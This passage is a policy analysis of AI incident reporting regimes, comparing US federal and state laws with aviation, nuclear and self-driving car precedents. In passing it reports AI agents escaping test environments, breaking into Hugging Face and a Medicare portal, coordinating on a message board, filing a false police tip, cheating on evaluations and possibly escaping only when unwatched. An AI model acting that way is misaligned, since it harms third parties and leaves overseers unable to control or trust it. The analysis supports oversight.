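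Many offices would still want to know. CAISI tests for both kinds of danger. The NSA would want to know about the software flaws, as would CISA, which would need to help get them fixed before others found them. Under the 2024 memorandum, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security would have an interest in the virus. Michael would probably want to hear about both. Cal OES would eventually learn of them through the developer's regular summary of risks from internal use, but that summary might be months away and contain little detail.

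None of these seven offices has a clear legal right to a prompt report. The developer may have agreed to share test results under the government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Outsiders cannot check what the framework requires. The White House finalized it in August but had not published it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

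A conscientious developer would probably report to its usual contact at CAISI and leave the government to pass the information on, which might work well. But if the developer sent its cyber findings to CISA and its biological findings to Homeland Security's specialists, perhaps no single office would notice that one model had both abilities. The combination might be more useful to someone planning an attack on a city than either ability alone.

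Something similar has already happened with cryptography, a simpler subject. In early December, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and that the NSA had asked them to pause the research. This didn't require an AI reporting law, but the companies were willing to talk, and codebreaking is the NSA's specialty.

Under Moran's bill, the developer in the example would send one report to Commerce within seven days, if Commerce had already designated the model. Commerce would then decide who else should see it.

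### A single desk, lead agencies or parallel reports

The government could handle overlapping responsibilities by creating one desk that receives every report, naming a lead agency for each risk, or letting developers send separate reports to everyone concerned.

For several years, researchers have proposed a single recipient for reports. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) suggested that Congress create a voluntary national hub for reports of AI failures, security breaches and dangerous capabilities. They asked where a whistleblower at an AI lab would go, and there was no obvious answer.

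*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a compulsory version. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case," a set of claims about why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and demand information about the cause. One advantage of this trigger is that the developer would not need to classify the risk before reporting. In the January example, it would only have to check whether the test result contradicted something it had claimed.

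Lead agencies have more expertise. Officials who assess whether an AI model could help someone build nuclear weapons need security clearances and access to secret weapons data, and a general AI office would have few such people. But if reports go directly to lead agencies, the developer has to sort its report by type of risk. That is hard early on, and a report that covers two risks may get split between agencies.

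One advantage of parallel reports is that a single careless or politically cautious office cannot keep a warning from the rest of the government. CAISSI, for example, is supposed to be independent, but the administration recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Medicare portal breach also showed the danger of relying on one inbox to receive a warning.

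Parallel reporting requirements tend to multiply. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies, with different definitions, deadlines and forms. A company could have to work out several of them while responding to an attack.

Congress tried to improve cyber incident reporting in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The act gives covered companies 72 hours to tell CISA about a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. It left other reporting requirements in place and set up a council to make them more consistent. A company can skip the report to CISA if it sends substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar schedule, but only if that agency has an agreement to share reports with CISA. These requirements needed detailed rules before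 they could take effect. CISA published a draft in 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026, more than four years after the act passed.

Some of the differences between reporting rules that CIRCIA tried to reconcile exist for good reasons. The SEC wants a public statement for investors, while CISA wants a fast, confidential warning with technical details. One form cannot easily be used for both, so a single office for AI incident reports would not replace disclosure to shareholders or notices to people whose data an AI agent had copied.

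For the rest, a single desk looks like the best choice, if it must forward each report to the relevant lead agencies within hours. The developer would make one call, and specialists would still do the analysis. Sending every report to at least two agencies automatically would remove most of the risk that one office ignores it. The workload should be manageable because only about ten serious incidents from this year are publicly known, although a broad trigger would produce more reports. There is also very little to harmonize, unlike in cybersecurity, because almost no binding federal AI reporting duties exist yet. That will change if the Pentagon and Commerce each build their own system.

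### When a federal report would satisfy California

States also receive reports, and California's SB 53 includes a way to reduce duplicate reporting. It lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. Meeting that standard counts as complying with the state's reporting rules, and violating it is a violation of state law.

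The October key practices are voluntary federal guidance. Because guidance documents are included, California could enforce the practices under state law against a developer that chose to follow them, if Cal OES judged them equivalent.

A drawback of the clause is that California could accept a federal report in place of a report to the state without ever seeing it, because a federal standard can qualify even if it does not require developers to send anything to California. Under Moran's bill, for example, developers would report to Commerce, and the section on sharing covers only federal agencies. The bill also bars state governments from using the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

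SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal standard but does not require it to, so Cal OES could refuse until the federal recipient promises to send California a copy.

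## Has mandatory reporting worked in other industries?

The AI reporting laws are too new to have much of a track record, but US airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and medical device makers have had reporting duties for decades, and self-driving car companies have had them since 2021. Companies mostly report when the rule is clear and the event is hard to miss, but there is much less evidence that the reports make anyone safer.

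To find out whether mandatory reporting reduces harm, researchers need a measure of harm that doesn't come from the reports. If an airline files twice as many reports this year as last year, its flights may have become more dangerous, or its pilots may have become more willing to admit mistakes.

Some US states require companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that this requirement reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring companies from unsafe practices. Victims file these complaints, so better reporting by companies can't by itself explain the fall.

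Kesari also found that a gap in a law's wording can matter a lot. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the gap.

### Aviation, and a copy that failed

US airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the government. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can also send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), set up in 1975. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, generally cannot use them to punish anyone. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license, even if the FAA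 learns of the violation some other way. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than 2 million reports, and Wei and Heim describe it as the gold standard for voluntary systems. It regularly produces warnings about hazards and has provided information that no other source had. Flying has become much safer over the decades ASRS has operated, but nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented, because engines, training and collision-warning equipment also improved.

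One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that others had also filed. The AI laws, by contrast, place the duty to report almost entirely on the developer.

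The Federal Railroad Administration tried to copy ASRS with a confidential system also run by NASA, but it mostly failed. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. NASA's neutrality was not enough to make the system succeed. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in designing ASRS, and it runs another of its voluntary programs in partnership with labor unions, but AI companies have hardly any unions.

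### Reactors, medical devices and hospitals

Operators of US nuclear reactors have some of the shortest reporting deadlines in any industry. They must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many lesser events, such as an automatic emergency shutdown. Operators can meet these deadlines because control rooms are staffed day and night and the rules list specific events to report. The notices' effect on safety is hard to isolate because the commission also licenses the operators and keeps its own inspectors at every plant. Those inspectors make it harder for a company to leave something out of its reports.

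Medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, usually within 30 days. These reports make up an estimated 90% of those in the agency's central database, according to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite. Without the legal duty, the agency would presumably know far less. Consumer reports don't make up the difference, since few consumers take their complaints to the government. In a European Commission poll, 81% of those who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency.

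Many incidents in hospitals are never reported, even internally. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' own incident reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. One reason was that staff often did not see an event as something they should report. A government deadline could not have helped with those cases, because nobody in charge of reporting knew about them.

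Requiring reports only for severe incidents can also exclude most of the incidents a hospital knows about. US hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, but in one hospital study, fewer than 1% of the reported safety incidents had caused major harm and 82% had caused none, so a rule that covered only major harm would have missed nearly all of them. That may be acceptable for a regulator trying to hold someone responsible, but it leaves out most of the incidents a hospital could learn from.

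### Four years without a cyber rule

CIRCIA will require a company to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, but this duty can't be judged yet because it hasn't taken effect. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 to finish the rules. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

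Much of the argument has been about scope. Companies told CISA that its draft covered too many businesses and would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents (Mondaq, 2026). CISA held another round of public meetings in June (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the text of the final rule is not public, so nobody outside government knows how far CISA has narrowed it.

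Congress left CISA to decide who must report and which incidents count, and four years later no private company has to report anything under the law. An AI bill could be delayed in the same way. Representative Moran's bill avoids part of this problem by listing the reportable events, but no developer would have to report until the Commerce Department designated it.

### Crash reports from self-driving cars

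The closest precedent for AI incident reporting is the Standing General Order issued in 2021 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It went to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. NHTSA did not need a new law, because Congress had already given it the power to order anyone to file reports about vehicle safety.

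The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving under certain conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to pay attention throughout. If a crash on a public road is serious enough, the company must report it if either system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

Before the order, NHTSA relied on quarterly reports from manufacturers. According to the agency's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, those reports covered a death only if someone other than the manufacturer had alleged a defect, and they did not identify which vehicles had automated systems.

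NHTSA has amended the order three times. The 2023 amendment created a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The 2025 amendment relaxed the order more broadly.

| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days |
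| Only an air bag deployment or a tow-away | Five days | Five days, but tow-aways count only for automated driving systems |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly | Monthly, but minor damage no longer always counts |
| Crash involving several companies | Each company reported | Usually one company reports |
| Month with nothing to report | The company had to confirm this | No report |

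NHTSA gave up the one-day deadline for practical reasons. Companies needed staff on call every weekend and holiday to meet it, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly right after a particularly noteworthy crash. A very short deadline seems worthwhile only if the agency receiving the report is ready to act on it.

If a Level 2 car hits a wall and has to be towed away, but no air bag deploys and nobody goes to a hospital, its maker no longer has to report the crash. Consumer Reports criticized this change, arguing that NHTSA should have strengthened the program.

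For planning purposes, NHTSA estimates that the order will produce reports of about 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and up to about 3,704 involving Level 2 systems. It estimates that each report takes about two hours, or roughly $250 in staff time at the hourly rate it uses. The total cost is about $2.4 million a year, assuming an average of 110 companies are subject to the order. When NHTSA asked for comments on a three-year extension in 2026, most of the 14 responses supported it.

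### What the crash data can't answer

None of this shows whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, or are becoming safer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes and another reports 20. If the first company's cars drove 50 million miles and the second's drove 1 million, the second has ten times the crash rate, but the reports alone would make the first look worse.

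Other context is missing besides distance. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the IIHS, a highway safety research institute, found Waymo's crash data promising but narrow. Insurers still wanted credible figures on how often automated cars crash, how badly, why, and what the repairs cost.

Companies also differ in what share of their crashes they learn about. A robotaxi has many sensors and a fleet operator who watches it, so a detailed report can follow quickly. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some send little data back to the manufacturer. The manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner reports it, and the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. The reporting period starts only when the company receives notice of the crash, so a carmaker with good monitoring can appear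 to have more crashes than a rival that knows less about its cars.

The public data have other weaknesses. Two reports may describe the same crash without enough detail to match them. A company can also ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the written description of a crash, the version of the driving system, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Another company trying to avoid the same mistake would probably want those details most.

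Some dangerous behavior never triggers a crash report. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's robotaxis drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo recalled its software and said it had fully deployed a fix by November 17, 2025, but most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. On November 6, 2026, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) puts the number of vehicles involved at nearly 2,900.

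Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions. The order covers only crashes, so it would not have required the company to report any of these cases. The same fault could easily kill a child, but NHTSA needed another source to learn about it.

### What Cruise left out

In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a unit of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then moved again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

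Cruise gave NHTSA a video the next day that included what happened after the collision. Later that day it filed the required one-day report, but the written description left out the dragging. The ten-day report also left it out, and Cruise added it only in an update the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise maintained that it had carried out a reasonable review in good faith.

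NHTSA disagreed, and in September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and submit a plan for complying with the order, Fortune (2024) reported. Cruise also accepted two years of additional reporting, including on software updates, according to SFist (2024). That November it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a further $500,000 under a three-year deal to avoid prosecution (Claims Journal (2024); U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

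This is partly a success for compulsory reporting. Cruise had to put its account in writing, but officials could check that account only because they had the video. Under the three US state laws on AI, a developer can meet its reporting duty with a short description and no logs. If the developer left something out, the state would have little to check the description against.

Stopping its driverless service probably hurt Cruise more than the $2 million in federal penalties did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took away its permission to carry passengers without a driver in San Francisco, and Cruise suspended driverless operations across the country. US states do not license AI models, so a developer that filed a misleading report would not risk losing a license.

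Carmakers had avoided disclosure before, in less obvious ways. Wei and Heim describe a period when NHTSA's rules were unclear about which safety-defect documents manufacturers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers, or argued that a problem had nothing to do with safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles over the same issues NHTSA had identified.

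### Regulators and neutral recipients

Wei and Heim studied nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Reports that companies are legally required to make usually go to a regulator. Agencies without the power to punish tend to run the systems meant for learning. These agencies are easier to trust, and they may also be more willing to hear bad news, because a regulator can look incompetent if it collects many reports about the industry it supervises.

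There is some evidence that letting the public complain to a regulator improves product safety, especially if the regulator can then act against the company. Wei and Heim don't conclude that one kind of recipient is better in general, and aviation uses both kinds.

Illinois's arrangement is awkward by this standard. From January, its developers must send every incident report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, the only official who can sue them for a fine. This may make developers more careful with their models, as this kind of reporting seems to have done with data breaches, but it is unlikely to encourage frank accounts of what went wrong.

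The US Coast Guard also offers a precedent for a single federal desk that would forward AI reports to the right agencies. It runs a center that takes reports of pollution, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the agency responsible.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, argues that nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens are good templates for AI because the worst accident in each could quickly kill thousands of people. That is a good reason to want reports about AI, but it doesn't show that the same methods will work. Aviation's method did not suit railroads, which can also have deadly accidents.

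One difference is that there are few frontier AI developers, so anonymity will do little to protect them. ASRS can protect a pilot by removing a name because there are hundreds of thousands of other pilots. If NASA removed OpenAI's name from a report about 700 agents attacking a platform for sharing AI models, most readers in the industry would still guess whose agents they were. Anonymity could, however, protect an individual employee. Wei and Heim add that general-purpose models can cause harm in almost any industry, while aviation's problems mostly stay within aviation.

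A small industry also has advantages. NHTSA can't investigate 9,000 crashes a year in depth, but a government could investigate each of the ten or so serious AI incidents known from 2026. In this respect AI is more like nuclear power than road traffic. Statistics will be of little use with so few cases, and the details of each will matter more.

Another difference is that AI models change quickly. An airliner may fly for 30 years, so a report about a faulty part stays useful for a long time, but an AI developer may replace its model within months. NHTSA has a milder version of this problem with cars that receive software updates over the air, and it gives this as a reason for wanting some reports monthly instead of quarterly. However, much of what went wrong in 2026 had little to do with a particular model, so the lessons should still apply after the models are replaced. For example, test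 environments had internet connections they should not have had, and OpenAI's staff did not pass on what they knew about the message board.

Aviation investigators can often examine a broken part and agree on why it failed. AI has no such settled methods, and Wei and Heim describe the investigation and analysis of AI incidents as immature. OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct what their agents did, but explaining why a model attacked a target it had reason to think was real involves much more interpretation. A first report should therefore concentrate on what happened. NHTSA's order is a useful model because a company has to file whether or not it has verified the information or agrees with it. Under a rule like that, OpenAI could not have cited its need to investigate the Medicare breach as a reason to wait.

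The comparison with aviation is weakest for detection. A plane crash is obvious, but an AI agent can break into a government server without anyone noticing for weeks. In this respect, AI agents are more like cars with Level 2 driver assistance, whose makers can't report crashes they never hear about. But carmakers often lack the data, whereas OpenAI already had the records of its agent's intrusion. A duty to search such records regularly would therefore be more practical for AI developers than for carmakers.

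Searching won't be enough if the people who find something don't recognize it as reportable, as happened in the hospitals and, in June, with the message board at OpenAI.

Until 2025, NHTSA required companies with no new crashes to file a monthly report confirming this. That rule may suit AI better than cars. It produced a lot of paperwork with little information from more than 100 companies, but a handful of frontier developers could comply with almost no effort. California would at least know whether its developers had looked for incidents and found none or had simply not reported.

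## Which events should have to be reported, and how quickly?

A developer that searches its own records will find far more misbehavior by AI agents than any government would want reported. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff found the agents' message board but let the run continue, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A reporting law has to distinguish warnings like that one from routine misbehavior, in terms an on-call engineer can apply.

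### Five possible triggers

Lawmakers and researchers have suggested at least five conditions that could make a report compulsory:

- actual harm above a threshold, such as a death or $1 billion in damage, which is how most of the state-law definition works;
- a control incident as US federal guidance defines it, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company;
- a near miss;
- information likely to change the government's or the public's view of a risk, which Arnold and Llerena propose;
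- any event that weakens a claim in a "national security case", a safety argument that the developer writes before releasing a model, as *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes.

The table applies each trigger to two real events and a hypothetical one. In the hypothetical, a developer finds that a model can coach a novice through growing a dangerous virus, but the model never leaves its test environment.

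| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in | Unfinished visa applications | Dangerous capability, no escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm above the state-law thresholds | No | No | No |
| Control incident | Yes | Probably, if the filings count as "significant" | No, because the testers asked for the behavior |
| Control near miss | No, it was a full incident, but earlier warnings might qualify | Only if the filings were too minor to be an incident | Probably not |
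| Information likely to change the view of a risk | Yes | Probably, at least for the first form | Yes |
| Event that weakens a national security case | Not for the unreleased model that did most of it | Only if the case covered testing and claimed that the model stays on task | Yes, if the model is public and its case denied the ability |

The harm trigger is easy to apply but covers none of the three events. A control-incident trigger covers the break-in and probably the visa forms. It doesn't cover the virus coaching, because the model did what its testers asked, so a law that used this trigger would need a separate rule for dangerous capabilities. Representative Moran's bill lists dangerous capabilities as well as misbehavior.

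### What makes an event a control incident

The definition by NIST, NSA and CISA covers an agent's action only if the action is significant, the agent took it without being instructed to, and it compromises limits that the operator set explicitly or implicitly.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. OpenAI's instruction to hack covered only an exercise, so hacking Hugging Face's servers counts as uninstructed. The false police tip is a harder case, because Anthropic had not forbidden the model to fill in forms. Sending the police an invented sighting probably broke an implicit limit, but a company facing a fine could argue that the model did as it was told.

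The definition therefore excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in something, such as a web page, that an agent reads and follows. It also excludes actions caused by a backdoor deliberately built into a model. These exclusions make sense if the aim is to learn how agents behave when nobody is directing them. After a prompt injection, the operator needs to shut out an attacker, whereas after a control incident the fault lies in the model or the limits around it.

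A developer may need days to work out which of these has happened, so a law that uses the definition should require notice before the cause is known. The definition also does not say whether one agent can instruct another, which matters for the message board. Since it refers to "one or more" agents, the sensible reading treats the group as a single source of uninstructed action. Otherwise OpenAI could describe most of the attack on Hugging Face as instructed.

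Control incidents overlap only partly with cybersecurity incidents, which federal law defines by their effect on information and computer systems. The false police tip, for example, was a control incident (on the reading above) but not a cybersecurity one. The agencies' examples of such incidents include an agent that moves physical machinery or makes a payment without authorization. A developer relying on its existing cybersecurity procedures could easily miss these incidents, because no computer would show signs of an attack.

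The definition usefully applies regardless of why the agent overstepped. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that this year's testing failures came from faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them. Such events would count whether or not that is the whole explanation, and the agencies specifically list an agent that exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error. California's deception category, by contrast, depends on how the model misled its developer.

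### Near misses

The same guidance defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. This definition could cover many events. For example, if a firewall stops an agent from reaching an outside server, a careful developer might decide that the risk was foreseeable.

Moran's bill defines near misses more narrowly, counting an event only if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented it. The blocked connection would not qualify, because the developer's firewall stopped it. The event would qualify if the firewall had failed and the agent had reached a water plant's controls that happened to be offline for maintenance.

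This is a good way to sort near misses, since a safeguard that works is much less informative than one that fails. It can go wrong when a developer has several layers of protection. An agent that defeats four of them and stops at the fifth has met a working safeguard, but a regulator would want to know about the other four. (Elsewhere, the bill separately covers attempts to get around safeguards, so it would catch this case.)

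GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends making near misses reportable and covering events during training, evaluation and internal use. Both changes seem necessary. Even a law that defines near misses well could exclude most of the settings where they happen if it doesn't cover those stages.

### Triggers that depend on what people already believe

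Arnold and Llerena's trigger comes closest to covering everything in the table. It covers information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or that demonstrates a failure of safety or security. But to judge what is unexpected, a developer would have to guess what officials already think. A company that didn't report something could say, perhaps honestly, that it thought nobody would be surprised. What counts as unexpected also changes over time, since the twentieth visa form revealed far less about AI agents than the first.

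Such a test would be hard to enforce with fines. It might work better as an instruction to the agency that writes the list of reportable events than as a rule for developers to interpret themselves.

In a national security example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. If such a person did so with the model's help, the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. This way, each model has its own list of reportable events, which the developer knows in advance.

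But the developer also writes the claims, and a vague claim is hard to weaken. The word "weakens" also has no lower limit. Each newly posted trick for getting past a model's safeguards weakens the case slightly, and requiring notice of every such post within a day would be exhausting. The proposal covers only models available to the public, although it notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. Without that extension, it would not cover most of the 2026 incidents.

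### Would a broad trigger produce too many reports?

Critics worry that broad triggers will produce a flood of trivial reports, leave companies unsure what vague terms require, and have engineers filling in forms when they should be containing an incident. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants clearly scoped definitions that draw on an evidence-based classification of harms.

Nobody knows how many reports a broad trigger would produce. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. Their estimate is a guess, but it makes the objection to a broad trigger more serious than the public cases alone would.

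Even so, there should be far fewer reports than escapes, because a developer would need to report a misconfigured test network only once, even if it let out a thousand agents. A properly staffed office could also handle hundreds of short reports a year, given that the US vehicle safety regulator plans for about 9,000 crash reports. And if there were thousands of separate escapes in one summer, a government would have a strong reason to want to know about them.

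The complaint about vague terms is justified for Moran's bill, which, read literally, would produce the flood of reports that its critics fear. For example, it covers any behavior "expressing that the model is attempting to" deceive evaluators, even if the behavior is insignificant. Arnold and Llerena quote a finding by METR that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. The bill exempts only behavior that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, so a developer that saw similar cheating in an ordinary test of ability might have to report it every time.

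A law could use severity scores to decide whether an event needs its own report and how soon. The federal guidance tells developers to set criteria and a scoring method for control incidents and near misses before any occur. The two factors it names are what the agent did without instruction and how much it affected internal or external systems. Developers would have hours to report an agent still active in a hospital's network, but could take longer to report one that opened the wrong file in a closed test.

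The severity score should reflect more than damage, because the message board hurt nobody and would rank near the bottom of a scale that counted only harm. All developers also need to use the same scale, but the agencies have left severity scores for future work. Until they finish, each company can decide which incidents are minor, as OpenAI did with the failed attempt to get data from an Australian institute.

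Staged reports deal with most of the concern about diverting engineers. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where fast reporting would hinder containment of an incident, the law could require a simple notice at first and a thorough account after the incident is over, or when officials ask for one. Moran's bill similarly requires the initial report to include the suspected cause and security implications only as far as the developer knows them, and the developer must send supplements as it learns more. A duty manager could write the first notice without taking anyone off the response. One omission is a deadline for the complete account, which the EU's Code of Practice sets at 60 days after the incident is resolved.

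For minor events, developers could send a periodic list that groups similar cases. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that periodic reporting saves time and avoids pressure to rush assessments before a release. Such lists would help governments spot patterns, but they would be too slow to work well as warnings. A quarterly list covering April to June might not have reached a government until after the July break-in, however well it described the message board.

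Any initial list of reportable events will need revision. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency narrow power to adjust it, partly because some events will become less informative once people understand them. Moran's bill lets the Commerce Secretary add events by regulation but doesn't expressly allow removing any, so the list might only grow. But a law that left the whole list to regulators could be delayed, as the federal cyber reporting law has been since 2022. It seems safer for Congress to write a short list that applies immediately and let the agency add and remove events.

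### Choosing a clock

A reporting deadline can run from when a company discovers an event, reasonably believes that a reportable event has occurred, or confirms one. Starting at confirmation should produce fewer false alarms. In its slides for a NIST workshop, the Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that leave no room for thorough analysis, and a company would be right to worry about reporting model misbehavior based on one strange log entry.

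If the deadline runs from confirmation, a company can delay its report by taking longer to confirm the incident, as OpenAI's four-week delay over the Medicare breach showed. Moran's bill, like the New York and Illinois laws, avoids this problem by starting the deadline when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Staged reporting makes the earlier start fairer, because the company can say in its first notice that it is not sure.

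The definition of a reportable event also affects how quickly a developer can report it. If a law covered any unauthorized entry into somebody else's computers, a developer would usually know that it had to report as soon as it understood what had happened. With a definition like California's deception category, it might know all the facts and still need weeks of legal analysis to decide whether it had to report. Apollo Research, which published the national security case proposal, similarly argues that when a company is under cyberattack, a complicated definition takes longer to apply and gives the attackers time to do more harm.

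The message board is a useful case for comparing deadline lengths. If a law had made it reportable on June 27, when an alert led OpenAI's responders to it, a 24-hour deadline would have expired on June 28, a seven-day deadline on July 4, and a 15-day deadline on July 12, in the middle of the break-in.

A reporting requirement might have helped even if the government understood the warning no better than OpenAI's responders did, because somebody at OpenAI would have had to write the report and probably get a manager to approve it. A report filed by July 4 might have alerted the leaders who handled the overloaded service the next day without knowing about the message board.

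A 24-hour deadline is worthwhile when an outsider can still do something useful, such as patching a server or changing stolen passwords. Seven days is enough to describe an event that is over, and 15 days or more is suitable for explaining it. Arnold and Llerena think that events like the Hugging Face breach may allow relatively relaxed deadlines, so that companies can concentrate on containing them. That is reasonable for the full account but less convincing for the first notice, because Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agent had attacked it.

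Victims often need to know about an incident sooner than the government does. The federal guidance treats coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government as separate practices, and a law could give each its own deadline. Otherwise a developer might report to a regulator on day seven while the company its agent broke into still hasn't fixed the vulnerability the agent used.

### When detection takes months

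None of these deadlines would have made much difference to the January incident that Anthropic found in August. A 24-hour deadline instead of a 15-day one would have shortened a delay of at least six months by two weeks.

Late detection results partly from how companies monitor their tests. According to Johnson, METR president Chris Painter told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain models under test, because people cannot sift through so much data. The federal guidance warns against depending on AI systems alone.

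A law could limit the time between searches of AI agents' records, as well as the time a company has to report what it finds. If OpenAI had had to search its agents' records every 30 days and report incidents within 15 days of finding them, it should have found the Medicare breach by July 19. Services Australia would then have heard by August 3, 45 days after the break-in instead of 83. This assumes that the search works, and Anthropic's first search this summer missed an incident.

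Searches also depend on the relevant data having been kept, so GovAI proposes that the law specify which data developers must preserve. The law would also require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it. Victims could then contact the right company without waiting for it to discover its own mistake.

Even with good monitoring, a falling number of reports would be hard to interpret. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that escapes can appear to stop either because a model no longer attempts them or because it has learned to attempt them only when nobody is watching.

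### Beyond frontier developers

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that computing thresholds like those in the state and EU laws cannot account for agents. In a memo on New York's law, they recommend criteria based on how autonomously a system works, where it is deployed and which tools it can use.

Matias and Zhang give an example from June that they find more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that AI models anyone can download and run could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. The two cases are hard to compare, since one was a research demonstration and the other hit a real company, but the worm shows that dangerous behavior does not require a frontier developer's computers.

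AI agents are also spreading quickly. Matias and Zhang report that by early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. A company that uses an agent to pay its bills may have the only record of what the agent did.

A reporting duty on the developer alone would miss nearly everything that happens after an open-weight model is released, because others run the model on their own machines and the developer sees none of the logs. Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend along the whole chain, from the developer to the businesses that deploy the model. Moran's bill goes a short way in this direction by covering anyone who modifies a model enough to push it over the Commerce Department's threshold, but a business that runs a powerful model without changing it would have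 no duty to report.

The case against a wider duty is mostly practical. A few frontier developers can maintain monitoring teams and lawyers, but a small business that uses an AI booking agent cannot. A training threshold is crude, but a company can check whether a model exceeds it, whereas lawyers could disagree about how autonomous an agent is. Matias and Zhang themselves note that no standards exist for AI incidents, and inconsistent reports would be much harder to use if they came from thousands of businesses rather than five. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

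Nearly all the known incidents of 2026 came from frontier developers, but that is a weak reason to cover only those companies. They had the records and, after July, a reason to search them. Similar events at ordinary businesses would have been less likely to come to light.

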